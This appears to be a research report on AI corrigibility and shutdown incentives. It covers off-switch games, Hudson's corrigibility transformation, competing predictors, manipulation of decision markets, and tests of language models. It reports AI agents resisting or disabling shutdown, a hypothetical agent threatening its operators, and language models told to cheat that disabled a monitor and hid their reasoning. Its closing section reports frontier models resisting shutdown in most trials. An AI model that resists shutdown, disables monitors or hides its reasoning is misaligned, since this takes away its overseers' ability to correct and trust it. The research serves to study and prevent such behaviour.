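In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant is considering an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60.

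| Assistant's choice | If Alice would like the hotel (60%) | If she would dislike it (40%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book it | 30 | −20 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, and obey the answer | 30 | 0 | 18 |

The assistant would give up to 8 units to keep Alice's veto working, whereas an indifferent agent would give up nothing. This could also give the assistant a reason to build helpers that obey her.

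The assistant gains from Alice's correct vetoes and loses from her mistaken ones (a new derivation). If it blocked her veto, it would book hotels that she dislikes, which are worth −20 on average. Its stake in a veto may seem to be −30, because it expects 30 if she approves and nothing if she refuses, but that would be right only if blocking a veto changed nothing else.

For the same reason, this agent doesn't accept every shutdown. If lightning were just as likely to strike when the hotel was a good choice as when it was a bad one, the assistant would have a reason to protect itself from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has much better information than the toddler about what it should do, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

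They extend the model to people who make mistakes. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

gain = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance of being overruled

Responsiveness is how much the probability of approval rises, on average, as the action becomes better for the human. The robot gains more from waiting when it is more uncertain about the human's utility and when the human's decisions follow their interests more closely. A robot that is certain of the human's utility waits only if the human never makes a mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

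Making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it struggle to choose useful actions to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. In the model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable its off switch, learn what the human wants from that source, and then decide for itself.

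### When the agent stops deferring

The incentive to ask shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. In another of Neth's examples, the assistant thinks the hotel's value to Alice lies between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Neth then adds a small probability that Alice's answer misrepresents her preference. If it is above about 1.2%, the assistant does better by booking without asking. In the −40 to 60 case, the assistant would keep asking until the error rate reached about 31% (calculated for this report).

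The agent may still want to hear Alice's answer. With a 2% error rate, asking and obeying is worth 39.7, while asking and then deciding freely is worth 40. If Alice refused, the agent would still expect booking to be worth about 2.8, because it would think there was a fair chance that she really wanted the hotel. It would therefore book despite her refusal. The 39.7 and 2.8 figures are new.

Neth also questions whether agents will always want information. The theorem that free information never hurts applies to an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will revise its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence that could mislead it. The calculations quickly become too large for any practical system to always follow the standard rule, so a sensible agent would not be certain that it will follow it.

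One could reply that an agent with good reason to think a refusal is mistaken shouldn't obey it. Neth accepts that this may be reasonable if the agent starts with sensible beliefs. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly. If deference depends on the agent's initial beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get those beliefs right instead.

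Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows what can happen if the agent's model of what the human values is wrong. In its example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human and another action is worth 1, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus. The faulty agent is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, but it thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are above 1, so it prefers the risky action whatever the human says about θ.

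If θ is 1, the faulty agent ignores the shutdown command and the human loses 50 units. This happens 5% of the time, often enough that, on average, the human would be better off without the agent. When Carey hard-codes obedience to the command, the human can get an average of 0.9 units, but only if the agent can't avoid the situation in which the command reaches it. Carey argues that an off switch is for when other safeguards have failed, so it should depend on one small, checked component rather than on the agent's whole model of human preferences.

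Deference can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the human and the AI system each see something the other doesn't. In the paper's example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern, and only the user knows which operating system version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the value of running the code in each case.

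| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which type of code it has, so the user's best response is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair's best possible policy is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, which averages (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So a perfectly rational user and an assistant that shares the user's goal both do better when the assistant sometimes bypasses the off switch.

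Garber and colleagues prove that an AI system can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information, or the system less, can make the system defer less often. The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the system knows. Designers can't rely on that assumption, because shutdown matters most when a powerful system has information that people lack.

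Deference may also fade as an agent learns. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and no longer expects people to correct its mistakes. Human oversight is then only a risk to the goal. Even if the goal is everyone's welfare, the agent may gain by manipulating its overseers, because they are few and any harm to them barely changes total welfare. Clark's argument assumes that welfare adds up across people, and it doesn't apply to an agent that still expects oversight to improve its decisions.

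### The cost of getting the principal's utility wrong

Giving an expert a share in a project works only if the project's measured value includes everything the principal cares about. Suppose action A earns a profit of 10 and action B earns 12, but B causes pollution, which the principal values at −5 and the accounts leave out. An expert with a share of the profit recommends B, even though the principal would prefer A by 3 units. A bigger share strengthens the expert's preference for B.

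In the off-switch game, designers don't have to write down the human's utility, but they do have to give the agent a prior that includes the true utility and an accurate account of how people's commands relate to it. A compensating term needs neither, because it balances whatever utility function the agent already has. Designers who replace indifference with a shared goal therefore still face the difficulty of specifying what people want, which is why they wanted an off switch.

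The stake the principal provides must also outweigh anything else the agent wants. In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) consider a city that asks climate scientists about flood risk before deciding how much to spend on barriers. Some of the scientists would profit from the construction, and others own land that would lose value because of it. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that if the city's decision depends on the scientists' beliefs at all, no payment scheme with a finite budget can guarantee the decision the city would make if it knew those beliefs. The worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to the outside interests divided by the budget. Training could likewise leave an AI agent with goals that compete with the stake its designer intended.

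### Agents that want to be shut down

A designer can avoid specifying all of human utility by giving the agent a stake in shutdown. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed shutdown-seeking agents, whose ultimate goal is to be shut down. Such an agent has no reason to resist the off switch, and if it escapes human control, its goal is still to stop running. But it violates a requirement in *The shutdown problem* (2024) that an agent must not try to get its shutdown button pressed.

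A shutdown-seeking agent that can easily switch itself off would do so at once. Carey's paper describes a similar case where the designer gives the agent a large reward for shutting down. The agent then obeys shutdown commands even when it is faulty, but it also shuts down when it is working properly, so the human gets nothing from it. To get useful work from such an agent, the designer has to keep the switch out of its reach and let it earn shutdown by finishing its task.

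The agent then has a reason to look for other ways to get people to press the switch. As a new example, suppose it values shutdown at 10 units, and the operators are 90% likely to shut it down if it finishes its work and 99% likely if it threatens them. The threat raises the expected value of shutdown from 9 units to 9.9, so the agent works honestly only if making the threat takes at least 0.9 units more effort than doing the work. Operators could try to discourage threats by refusing to shut down an agent that makes them, but they would then have to leave a dangerous agent running.

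## Can the agent be paid before the outcome is known?

Agents that resist shutdown and agents that seek it both have an incentive to influence whether they are shut down, because they receive their reward after the operator decides. The corrigibility transformation, which Hudson published in October 2025 and revised in August 2026, instead rewards the agent after it chooses an action but before the action has any effect. The reward is a prediction of how well that action would serve the agent's original goal.

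### Four steps

Hudson turns an existing goal into a corrigible one as follows:

1. As soon as the agent chooses an action, it receives the total future reward that the original goal predicts for that action. It cares about no later payment. This isn't enough by itself, because the prediction is lower for actions likely to end in shutdown, so disabling the button still pays.
2. The agent gains the power to refuse. With each action, it also decides whether to accept or refuse any update that arrives in the meantime, where an update is a shutdown or a change of goal. Refusing uses up nothing, so the agent has no reason to give up anything to stop people from sending requests.
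3. The agent receives the predicted value of refusing even if it accepts, so it no longer gains by refusing.
4. A small bonus for accepting breaks the tie.

The reward for an action is therefore

reward = Q(action, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts

where Q is the predicted value under the original goal and δ is the bonus. In Hudson's grid, with its shutdown-request tile and disabling button, suppose that reaching the target is worth 10, the detour to the button lowers this to 9, the tile triggers a request half the time, and the bonus is 0.5 (all invented figures).

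| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept | 5 | 10.5 |
| Detour to the button, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Detour to the button, accept | 9 | 9.5 |

The original agent takes the direct route and refuses any request to stop. If the designer removed its power to refuse, it would take the detour, since 9 is more than 5. The transformed agent takes the direct route and accepts any request, as the designer wanted. It knows that a request will end its work half the time, but by then it has already received its 10.5 units.

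The agent has no incentive to cause or prevent a shutdown request, because its reward is the same whether or not one arrives. Looping back over the tile to trigger a request would waste time, which lowers the prediction, and would gain nothing, because the agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept even if nobody asks. Any positive bonus works, whereas a fixed reward for shutting down had to fall within a narrow range.

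The transformation also avoids the problem of managing the news (this derivation is new). The compensating term depended on there being no press, and in the coin example the arm made the absence of a press a sign of heads. Hudson's prediction depends instead on the agent refusing, which is the agent's own choice and carries no information about the coin. An agent that refuses gets 10 on heads and nothing on tails even with the arm, so building the arm is worth 5 minus whatever the building uses up.

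In a forum version of the paper, *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, Hudson stresses that this involves no false beliefs. The agent really can refuse here, whereas causal indifference requires it to imagine a button that won't move.

### What the theorem guarantees

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if its goal were certain to survive updates. This applies only to updates sent through designated channels, such as an official shutdown button. The main theorem states that the transformation makes a corrigible version of any "basic" goal, meaning one that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has, and that the new agent serves the original goal as well as an agent that pursues it directly until the first request arrives.

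This second claim holds only if an action has the same results whatever the agent's goal. Hudson expects that when this condition fails, the corrigible agent will usually benefit, because people are more willing to cooperate with an agent they can correct. Another result is that no other corrigible goal serves the original goal better if updates never take effect.

The comparison stops at the first request, so it leaves out what is lost when an unprepared agent shuts down. In the earlier handover example, the transformed agent plans as though it will refuse, so it sees preparing as a waste of 1 unit, even if a press is 90% likely (a new calculation). Other agents that are fully indifferent to a press share this drawback. The designer can include the handover in the original goal, but only if they anticipate the need for it.

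On the other hand, the transformed agent would recharge its battery, whereas Thornley's neutral agent neglects to (also new). A flat battery isn't a designated channel, so the prediction still counts the work the agent would lose. For the same reason, the agent may resist anyone who tries to stop it by another route. The forum post therefore suggests a network of designated signals, including several buttons, a spoken code phrase and a switch that triggers if someone disrupts the other channels.

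Early payment also lets operators stop an action halfway through. An agent whose payment depends on an action's results cares whether anyone interrupts that action. Hudson proves that an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can be indifferent to interruptions only if its reward depends solely on its situation and its choice. Early payment also protects the reward function from tampering, since the agent can't raise a payment it has already received by rewriting that function.

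### Ways of preventing updates that remain open

The transformation discourages the agent from preventing updates only when doing so uses up resources. If the disabling button were on the direct route, pressing it and leaving it alone would both earn 10.5, so the agent would have no reason to prefer leaving it alone. Hudson notes this in a footnote and advises designers to make sure that disrupting the update channels takes at least a small amount of resources. If the button were on a shortcut that raised the predicted value to 10.1, the agent would press it, as Holtman's agent would.

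Refusing must also have no consequences that lower the agent's payoff, including a power cut (a new derivation). Suppose that operators would cut the power after 40% of refusals. The direct route with refusal is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 8, less than the 9 from the detour. The transformed agent would therefore disable the requests, even though it intends to accept any request and nobody would need to cut the power.

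Hudson suggests that designers who worry about failed refusals can base the prediction on cases where the refusal succeeds. Hudson argues that this won't lead the agent to plan for bizarre situations, because a refusal is nearly certain to succeed. The argument holds only if the operators let refusals stand almost every time, including while training an agent they don't yet trust.

### Helpers and successors

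A corrigible agent could still build a helper that ignores requests. Hudson's extension gives the agent the power to refuse updates on behalf of every agent descended from it, and again rewards it as though it had refused. A helper that obeys people then has the same predicted value as one that doesn't, apart from any extra work needed to build it.

To offset this remaining difference, the agent receives a penalty whenever it creates a helper that is not itself corrigible in this way. The penalty is larger than the whole range of predicted values, so in the construction example it would easily outweigh the extra 0.01 units from machines that ignore the button. Hudson proves that under the extended goal, all later generations are corrigible too.

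The proof assumes a known list of actions that create incorrigible agents, which for the near future could include training a neural network on an incorrigible goal. Hudson offers no general definition of creating an agent, so the penalty faces the objection Soares and colleagues raised, that an agent would look for gaps in the wording. Hudson also argues in the forum post that designers could treat incorrigible helpers as part of a broader problem, since a corrigible agent should also avoid other harmful actions, such as starting a nuclear war.

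### The prediction behind the reward

A designer can calculate Q exactly in a small grid but not in most real settings, so Hudson proposes learning it with a "critic", a second output of the neural network that chooses the actions. Many reinforcement-learning systems already use critics, but here the critic's forecast is the agent's entire reward, and the agent takes the action with the highest forecast. This is the same arrangement as in a decision market, so Othman and Sandholm's result applies to the critic.

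Suppose a safe job is always worth 4 units, while a risky job is equally likely to be worth 0 or 12, an average of 6. The designer trains the critic to minimise its squared error. If the critic honestly predicts 4 and 6, the agent takes the risky job, and the average squared error is 36. If the critic instead predicts 3 for the risky job, the agent takes the safe job, so the false prediction is never tested and the critic's error is zero (a new calculation). The agent earns 2 units less on average.

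The training data can cause another problem even if the critic never manipulates anything. Accepting and refusing lead to the same results when no request arrives, so Hudson proposes that the critic also learn about refusing from cases in which the agent accepted and no request arrived. This can bring back managing the news (a new derivation). With the arm from the coin example, the coin lands heads in every case without a request. If the agent accepts 90% of the time, and the critic pools the accepted cases without a request with every case in which the agent refused, the critic will value the arm at about 9.1 units instead of 5. The designer can correct this by giving ten times the weight to cases in which the agent refused an actual request, much as Chen and colleagues pay more for forecasts about rarely tested actions.

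### Two predictors in competition

For the critic's incentive to manipulate, Hudson adapts the remedy from the earlier paper on joint scoring rules, which is to make two critics compete. Zero-sum scoring pays each predictor its own accuracy score minus the average score of its rivals. Hudson writes the expected score of predictor i after action a as

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − average of s(pⱼ, q) over the other predictors j

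Here s is a strictly proper scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike, the p's are the forecasts for action a, and q is the true distribution of its outcomes.

A predictable action raises every forecaster's score by the same amount, so subtracting a rival's score removes the effect. With a single forecaster, the problem came from the curvature of G. An honest rival's expected score is G(q), so under the quadratic rule with two outcomes, the expected difference is −2(p − q)², which is zero for every accurate forecast (a new derivation). Boeken and colleagues got a similar payment by observing the outcome twice under the same forecast, which is unnecessary with a well-informed rival.

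The next table applies this to the two jobs (also new). Both critics correctly predict 4 for the safe job, and the agent relies on the higher of the two predictions for each job. A critic's score is its rival's squared error minus its own.

| Predictions for the risky job (first critic, second critic) | Job taken | First critic's average error | Second critic's average error | First critic's score |
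|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | Risky | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 3 and 6 | Risky | 45 | 36 | −9 |
| 3 and 3 | Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the first critic lies alone, it loses 9. If both lie, neither gains, and either could gain 9 by switching to the truth. In an equilibrium, no predictor can do better by changing only its own report, so both lying is not an equilibrium.

Hudson's main theorem generalises this example. If there are at least two predictors, and the principal judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gives for it, then in every equilibrium the principal takes the best action and all forecasts for that action are honest. The proof relies on the fact that everyone's expected score is zero in equilibrium. With two predictors, this is because either can guarantee a zero by copying the other. The proof then rules out two kinds of lie:

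- Suppose a forecast makes some action look better than the best action really is. The principal takes an overrated action, and a rival who forecasts it honestly earns a positive score.
- Suppose a forecast underrates the best action. A rival who reports the truth gets the principal to take that action, and again earns a positive score.

The theorem allows more dishonesty about actions the principal doesn't take, but only up to a limit, because if a forecast for such an action is bad enough, a rival can profit by promoting that action and exposing the error.

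Other ways of combining forecasts also work. The principal can pick a predictor at random and follow its forecast, or can average the forecasts if there are two predictors and the principal maximises expected utility. Hudson also considers a principal who takes any action that the predictors disagree about. This makes honesty the only equilibrium for every action, but even slight noise in the forecasts would make the principal's choice almost random.

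A second theorem shows that any rule that treats all outcomes alike and achieves the same result whatever the principal's preferences must be zero-sum, apart from a term that depends only on the rivals' reports. Hudson concludes that developers are unlikely to create incentives for honesty by accident. The asymmetric rule and the shares in a project don't have to be zero-sum because they build in the principal's preferences.

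In one of Hudson's examples, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecaster that maximizes its score predicts exactly 70%, so these patients get no extra care and most of them die. Conditional forecasts don't help if there is only one forecaster. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast scores 0.82 on average without extra care and 0.68 with it (a new calculation), so the forecaster prevents the care by claiming that it would raise the risk above 90%. If a second forecaster reports the true 20%, the hospital provides the care, and the first forecaster, if it claimed 95%, scores about 1.1 less than the second on average.

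### When predictors differ or cooperate

These proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. An uninformed rival can restore the expert's original incentive to mislead the hospital. Suppose the hospital averages the expert's forecasts with those of a rival who knows nothing and always reports 50%. The rival's quadratic score is always 0.50, so the expert's expected lead is 0.18 with extra care and 0.32 without it. If the expert claims that the care is certain to kill the patient, the average forecast of death is 75% with care and 70% without it, so the hospital withholds the care (a new calculation).

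Hudson's proposal for the critics largely meets this condition, because both critics can be copies of the same network with the same information. But each copy must treat the other's forecast as fixed. Otherwise, a copy that assumed the other would always match its own forecast would expect a score of zero whatever it reported, and would have no reason to be accurate (also new).

The theorem also describes equilibria without showing that predictors will reach one, and it does not rule out agreements between them. *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (2020) describes an earlier proof that colluding forecasters can make a sure profit under any strictly proper rule, and that competitive rules, which score forecasters against one another, are vulnerable too. Suppose one forecaster believes the chance of rain is 40% and another believes it is 80%. Under the quadratic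 rule, if both report 60%, their combined score is 0.16 higher than if they had reported their beliefs, whether or not it rains. Under Hudson's formula with a third forecaster present, they would gain half of this at the third one's expense. Both figures are this report's own calculations.

Two predictors can't make such a profit together, because their scores always add up to zero. But for the same reason, a joint lie doesn't lower their combined score. If both wanted the hospital to withhold care for some other reason, only the temptation to betray each other would stop them. Cooperation can also help the principal. When the principal averages the forecasts of three or more predictors, one honest predictor may be unable to change the decision. Hudson proves that the principal still chooses the best action if groups can change their reports together.

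### Training predictors to compete

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A random neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated principal with random preferences usually chose the action that looked best. Hudson let the predictor learn from its own effect on the principal's choice during training, in order to provoke manipulation.

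With ordinary scoring, the predictor became more accurate about whichever action the principal took, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The principal's utility stopped rising earlier, and at a lower level, than with zero-sum scoring. Hudson explains that the problem reinforces itself, because the worse its forecast for an action becomes, the more the predictor gains by keeping the principal away from that action.

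A second experiment started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate. In one version of zero-sum training, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to get two slightly different forecasts from it. This reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it. Hudson suspects small disagreements help because the more accurate forecast then gains when the principal takes the disputed action.

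The results held up under several changes, including averaging the forecasts and replacing the logarithmic rule with the quadratic one. However, randomly switching off parts of one network only adds noise and doesn't reproduce the case where one predictor knows something important that the other doesn't.

### The transformation in small worlds

Hudson's tests of the corrigibility transformation itself use ordinary critics, so they don't show whether competing critics would work inside it. The first test extends the grid with the disabling button. Two tiles on the way to the target each trigger a shutdown 90% of the time, and each has its own disabling button. Only one of the tiles is a designated channel. Hudson trained each type of agent 64 times. The table shows what happened when only the designated tile was active.

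| Agent | Accepted shutdown | Refused a request | Disabled the designated tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 7.8% | 85.9% | 0% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9.4% | 82.8% | 0% |
| No power to refuse | 1.6% | 0% | 79.7% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 92.2% | 0% | 0% |

The agent that couldn't refuse usually went out of its way to disable the tile, as the theory predicts. The transformed agent accepted almost every request, and it always reached the target when the designated tile was inactive.

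The comparison with the large reward is less informative because it doesn't show how a fully trained agent with that reward would behave. The agent got 128 units for accepting shutdown and 32 for reaching the target, so with full training it would have accepted whenever it could. But all the agents had first practised refusing for 512 episodes, and 1,024 more episodes were apparently too few for this one to change. The transformation gives its bonus at every step, not just after a rare request, which may explain why its agents learned faster. That faster learning is a practical advantage.

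In the second test, an agent earned a reward for picking fruit, ripe or unripe. If it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it usually received an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. The ordinary agent refused about 95% of these updates. An agent that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervision. Where fruit was plentiful, it picked an average of about five unripe fruits when nobody was watching and 0.33 under supervision. The transformed agent accepted between 95% and 98% of updates.

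### What the language-model test shows

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Each received 64 programming problems whose tests no honest solution could pass. Hudson instructed the models to cheat and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop the code from running if it detected a plan to cheat. In two of the three versions, the models could also switch the monitor off.

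One version with this option told the model to pass the tests without getting caught. The other described the transformed goal, to "act as though you will disable the monitor" without actually disabling it. A fourth model, Qwen3.5-122B, judged whether the reasoning revealed the cheating or showed an attempt to conceal it.

| Model | Disabled the monitor, ordinary goal | Disabled it, transformed goal | Tried to conceal, ordinary goal | Tried to conceal, transformed goal |
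|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% | 3.1% | 46.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 100% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Average | 73.4% | 1.0% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The models cheated about as often under the transformed goal, at 92.2% compared with 87.0%. They were therefore still pursuing the task, even though the monitor caught nearly every attempt to cheat and no attempt at concealment succeeded.

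The fall in disabling shows little more than that the models followed instructions, because the transformed prompt told them not to disable the monitor. The fall in concealment is more informative, because the prompt didn't forbid concealment and even mentioned that it could help. A model that reasons as though it will switch off the monitor has no reason to conceal anything. But the ordinary prompt also told models not to get caught, and the transformed one didn't, which might explain some of the difference. Almost all of the concealment also came from a single model.

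A prompt can show that current models understand the transformed goal and can act on it when asked, but not that training with the transformed reward would give a model this goal, or that the model would keep to it when it had more to gain by resisting. Hudson expects training to instil the goal more robustly than a prompt does, but hasn't yet tested this on language models.

### A reader's objections

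A commenter on Hudson's forum post questioned whether the method suits modern training, which usually adjusts a model's choices directly instead of calculating a value for every possible action. Hudson replied that a critic model can estimate the values of a few sampled actions, and training can then favour the better ones. For language models, estimating the value of the situation before and after each action would be enough.

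The commenter also pointed out that the critic has to learn what happens when the agent refuses updates, which seems feasible only in a simulation. Hudson answered that a pretrained model would already understand much of the world, and that training any powerful agent outside a simulation is difficult. This only partly answers the objection, because Hudson's post says the agent must sometimes actually refuse during training to keep its predictions about refusing accurate. The developer therefore has to let an unfinished agent ignore some shutdown requests, which other methods don't require. Hudson conjectures that refusals could become rarer over time, and notes that operators could repeat an important request until the agent accepts it.

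Another objection is that the transformation assumes causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its present choice will cause. The commenter argued that language models can follow other theories, and that training shapes a whole policy rather than separate choices. An agent that chose as though it were settling all its steps at once might again want to prevent updates, because its earlier choices affect how good its situation is when each payment arrives (a new derivation). Hudson thinks training will favour causal reasoning by default and suggests training for it explicitly if it doesn't, but isn't sure this would be robust.

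Finally, the commenter argued that trained models don't pursue their reward at all. Hudson agrees that current models may not, and says they would then have less reason to resist updates. The transformed reward would still reinforce accepting updates at every step, even if the model had nothing like a goal. Hudson is highly confident of the results within the model and moderately confident that the model includes everything important, but has a nagging feeling that the solution can't be this easy.

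## Do people and AI systems steer outcomes this way in practice?

The results so far assume that an agent works out how its choices affect an event and acts on this whenever it benefits. Real traders may miss the opportunity or prefer to be honest, and it isn't clear that language models maximise anything. Market experiments and shutdown tests give some idea of how far the assumption holds.

### Traders who could profit from a bad decision

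*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) recruited 398 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person traded alone for eight rounds. Every round had two urns of 100 balls, each with either 32 or 68 black balls, and the trader knew the contents. A computer played the principal, whose goal was to draw a black ball. For each urn, it ran a market on the chance of drawing a black ball from that urn.

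For one group, the computer always drew from the urn with the higher final price and cancelled all trades on the other. Under this rule, in about half of the rounds, a trader could expect to earn more if the computer drew from the worse urn, much as the expert in the solar and wind example gained from the choice of solar. The trader could then correct the worse urn's price and push down the better urn's price.

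Teschner and colleagues made the incentive to manipulate easy to notice. The screen displayed the expected payout in each market, and manipulation paid about five times as much as honesty on average. A test on the rules had already screened out nearly half of the applicants. The table compares the remaining participants with three other groups.

| How the computer chose | Worse urn had the higher price | Computer drew from the worse urn |
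|---|---|---|
| Drew from both urns | 17.4% | – |
| Tossed a coin | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| At random, favouring the higher price | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always took the higher price | 21.8% | 21.8% |

Traders in the first two groups had no reason to lie, so their mistakes show how much error comes from careless or clumsy trading. The incentive to lie added only about three or four percentage points. Some people manipulated, but far fewer than the theory predicts for traders who maximise their expected pay. Teschner and colleagues admit that they too felt tempted not to manipulate when they tried out the experiment, because traders are used to pushing a price towards what they believe.

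In the experiment by Teschner and colleagues, choosing at random did not reduce manipulation, and it led to many more bad draws. This seems to count against the remedy proposed by Chen and colleagues, although the experiment may not have tested the complete rule. The rule also divides each payment by the probability of the chosen action, and Teschner and colleagues describe no such adjustment.

In a second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs, usually with two minutes per round. Prices were no less accurate when the computer followed them than when it tossed a coin, and Teschner and colleagues conclude that a second trader eliminates manipulation. A second trader should help somewhat, because they can profit by restoring the better urn's price.

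However, the data are too noisy to establish that manipulation disappeared. In the first experiment, the incentive raised the combined pricing error by 5.7 points in rounds where lying was profitable. The estimate for pairs was −0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −10 to +9 (calculated here from the published standard error), so an effect as large as the first one could easily have gone undetected.

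### Traders who want a particular decision

The people in those experiments cared only about their trading profits. Somebody who wants a particular policy may be willing to lose money on trades to get it. *Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2013) reports laboratory evidence that single-minded manipulators with enough money can make a prediction market useless. According to Teschner and colleagues, the manipulators in that experiment also fooled the people watching the prices.

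Hanson takes the opposite view in *Rah Price Manipulators* and cites two laboratory experiments in support. He argues that a manipulator willing to lose money gives informed traders more to win, so the prospect of manipulation attracts people who correct the price. Both findings can be right, because Hanson assumes a market that almost anyone can enter, and the correction works only if informed traders have enough money to outbid the manipulator.

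Suspicion of manipulation can also do harm when nobody attempts it. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), people in the role of managers made too little use of market prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion alone led them to choose worse policies even when every trader was honest.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this outside the laboratory by betting in 817 markets on Manifold, a website where people mostly traded in a play currency that they could convert into donations to charity. They randomly assigned the markets to three groups of about equal size. They bet the price up by five percentage points in one group, bet it down by five points in another, and left the third alone.

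This opened a ten-point gap between the first two groups. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so other traders had undone less than half of it by then. Markets with more traders recovered faster, closing 33% of the gap in a week, compared with 17% in markets with fewer. Recovery also seemed faster when another forecasting site covered the same question, perhaps because traders then relied less on the market price.

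Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. They moved each price by four points, which cost $15.72 on average. Over the six days for which they had full data, the effect on prices shrank but did not disappear.

These markets were small, and moving a large one would take far more money. But a decision market on a company's minor projects might be just as small, and if two projects were less than four points apart, a trade of this size could reverse the choice. Reversing it might be worth much more than $16 to the manager of the losing project.

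### Changing the event itself

Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices without affecting the events. A trader who does only this should expect to lose money when the bets pay out, because they bought contracts for more than they were worth. A trader who can also change the event may profit. Suppose they buy 1,000 contracts at 30 cents each on an event with a 30% chance of happening. If they can then raise that chance to 80%, their expected profit goes from zero to $500, minus the cost of interfering.

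Traders can steer an outcome directly when the outcome is a market price. The American Civics Exchange, a site for trading on political outcomes, awarded monthly prizes based on the value of each participant's contracts at current prices. Teschner and colleagues report that in the first month, some traders pushed prices just before the deadline, when nobody had time to push them back. The site then switched to a random, unannounced closing time.

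Some bets on cryptocurrencies have the same weakness. A trader who has bet on a coin's price at a particular moment can try to push the price briefly at that moment. To limit manipulation, the betting platform Polymarket began settling its markets on seven cryptocurrencies by an average price over time in August 2026 (Carter, 2026, *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation*). With a one-minute average, for example, pushing a price up by 1% for six seconds would raise the settlement price by only 0.1%. The change suggests that Polymarket took the threat seriously, but it does not show how often anyone had manipulated prices this way.

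*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* collects older cases, including Replication Markets, a project that paid people to forecast whether scientific findings would hold up. Testing the findings took a long time, so the project also paid forecasters early, based on an estimate calculated from their own answers. In one round, the organisers discovered a coordinated attack behind about a third of the answers. They judged that it would have changed some forecasts and prizes, but fewer than they had feared.

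The two kinds of manipulation can be hard to separate. In July 2017 an unknown polling firm published a poll in which the musician Kid Rock led Debbie Stabenow, a sitting US senator. Contracts on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing at 70. The political scientist Michael McDonald, who had seen messages from someone claiming to run the firm, believed the poll was a fake meant mainly to fool the press and only secondarily to move the betting market. The firm denied trying to move the market. Kid Rock shared the poll and later promised to take a "hard look" at running, so the poll may have slightly changed Stabenow's chance of re-election as well as the contract price.

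These cases confirm that some people with a stake in an event will influence it for their own benefit when they can. The cases can't show how common this is, since they came to light because something went wrong.

### Language models that face shutdown

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known shutdown test, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes in detail. They gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and had them run a command to receive each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

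OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. With an instruction to comply with shutdown in the prompt, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else lowered Grok 4's rate to 2%.

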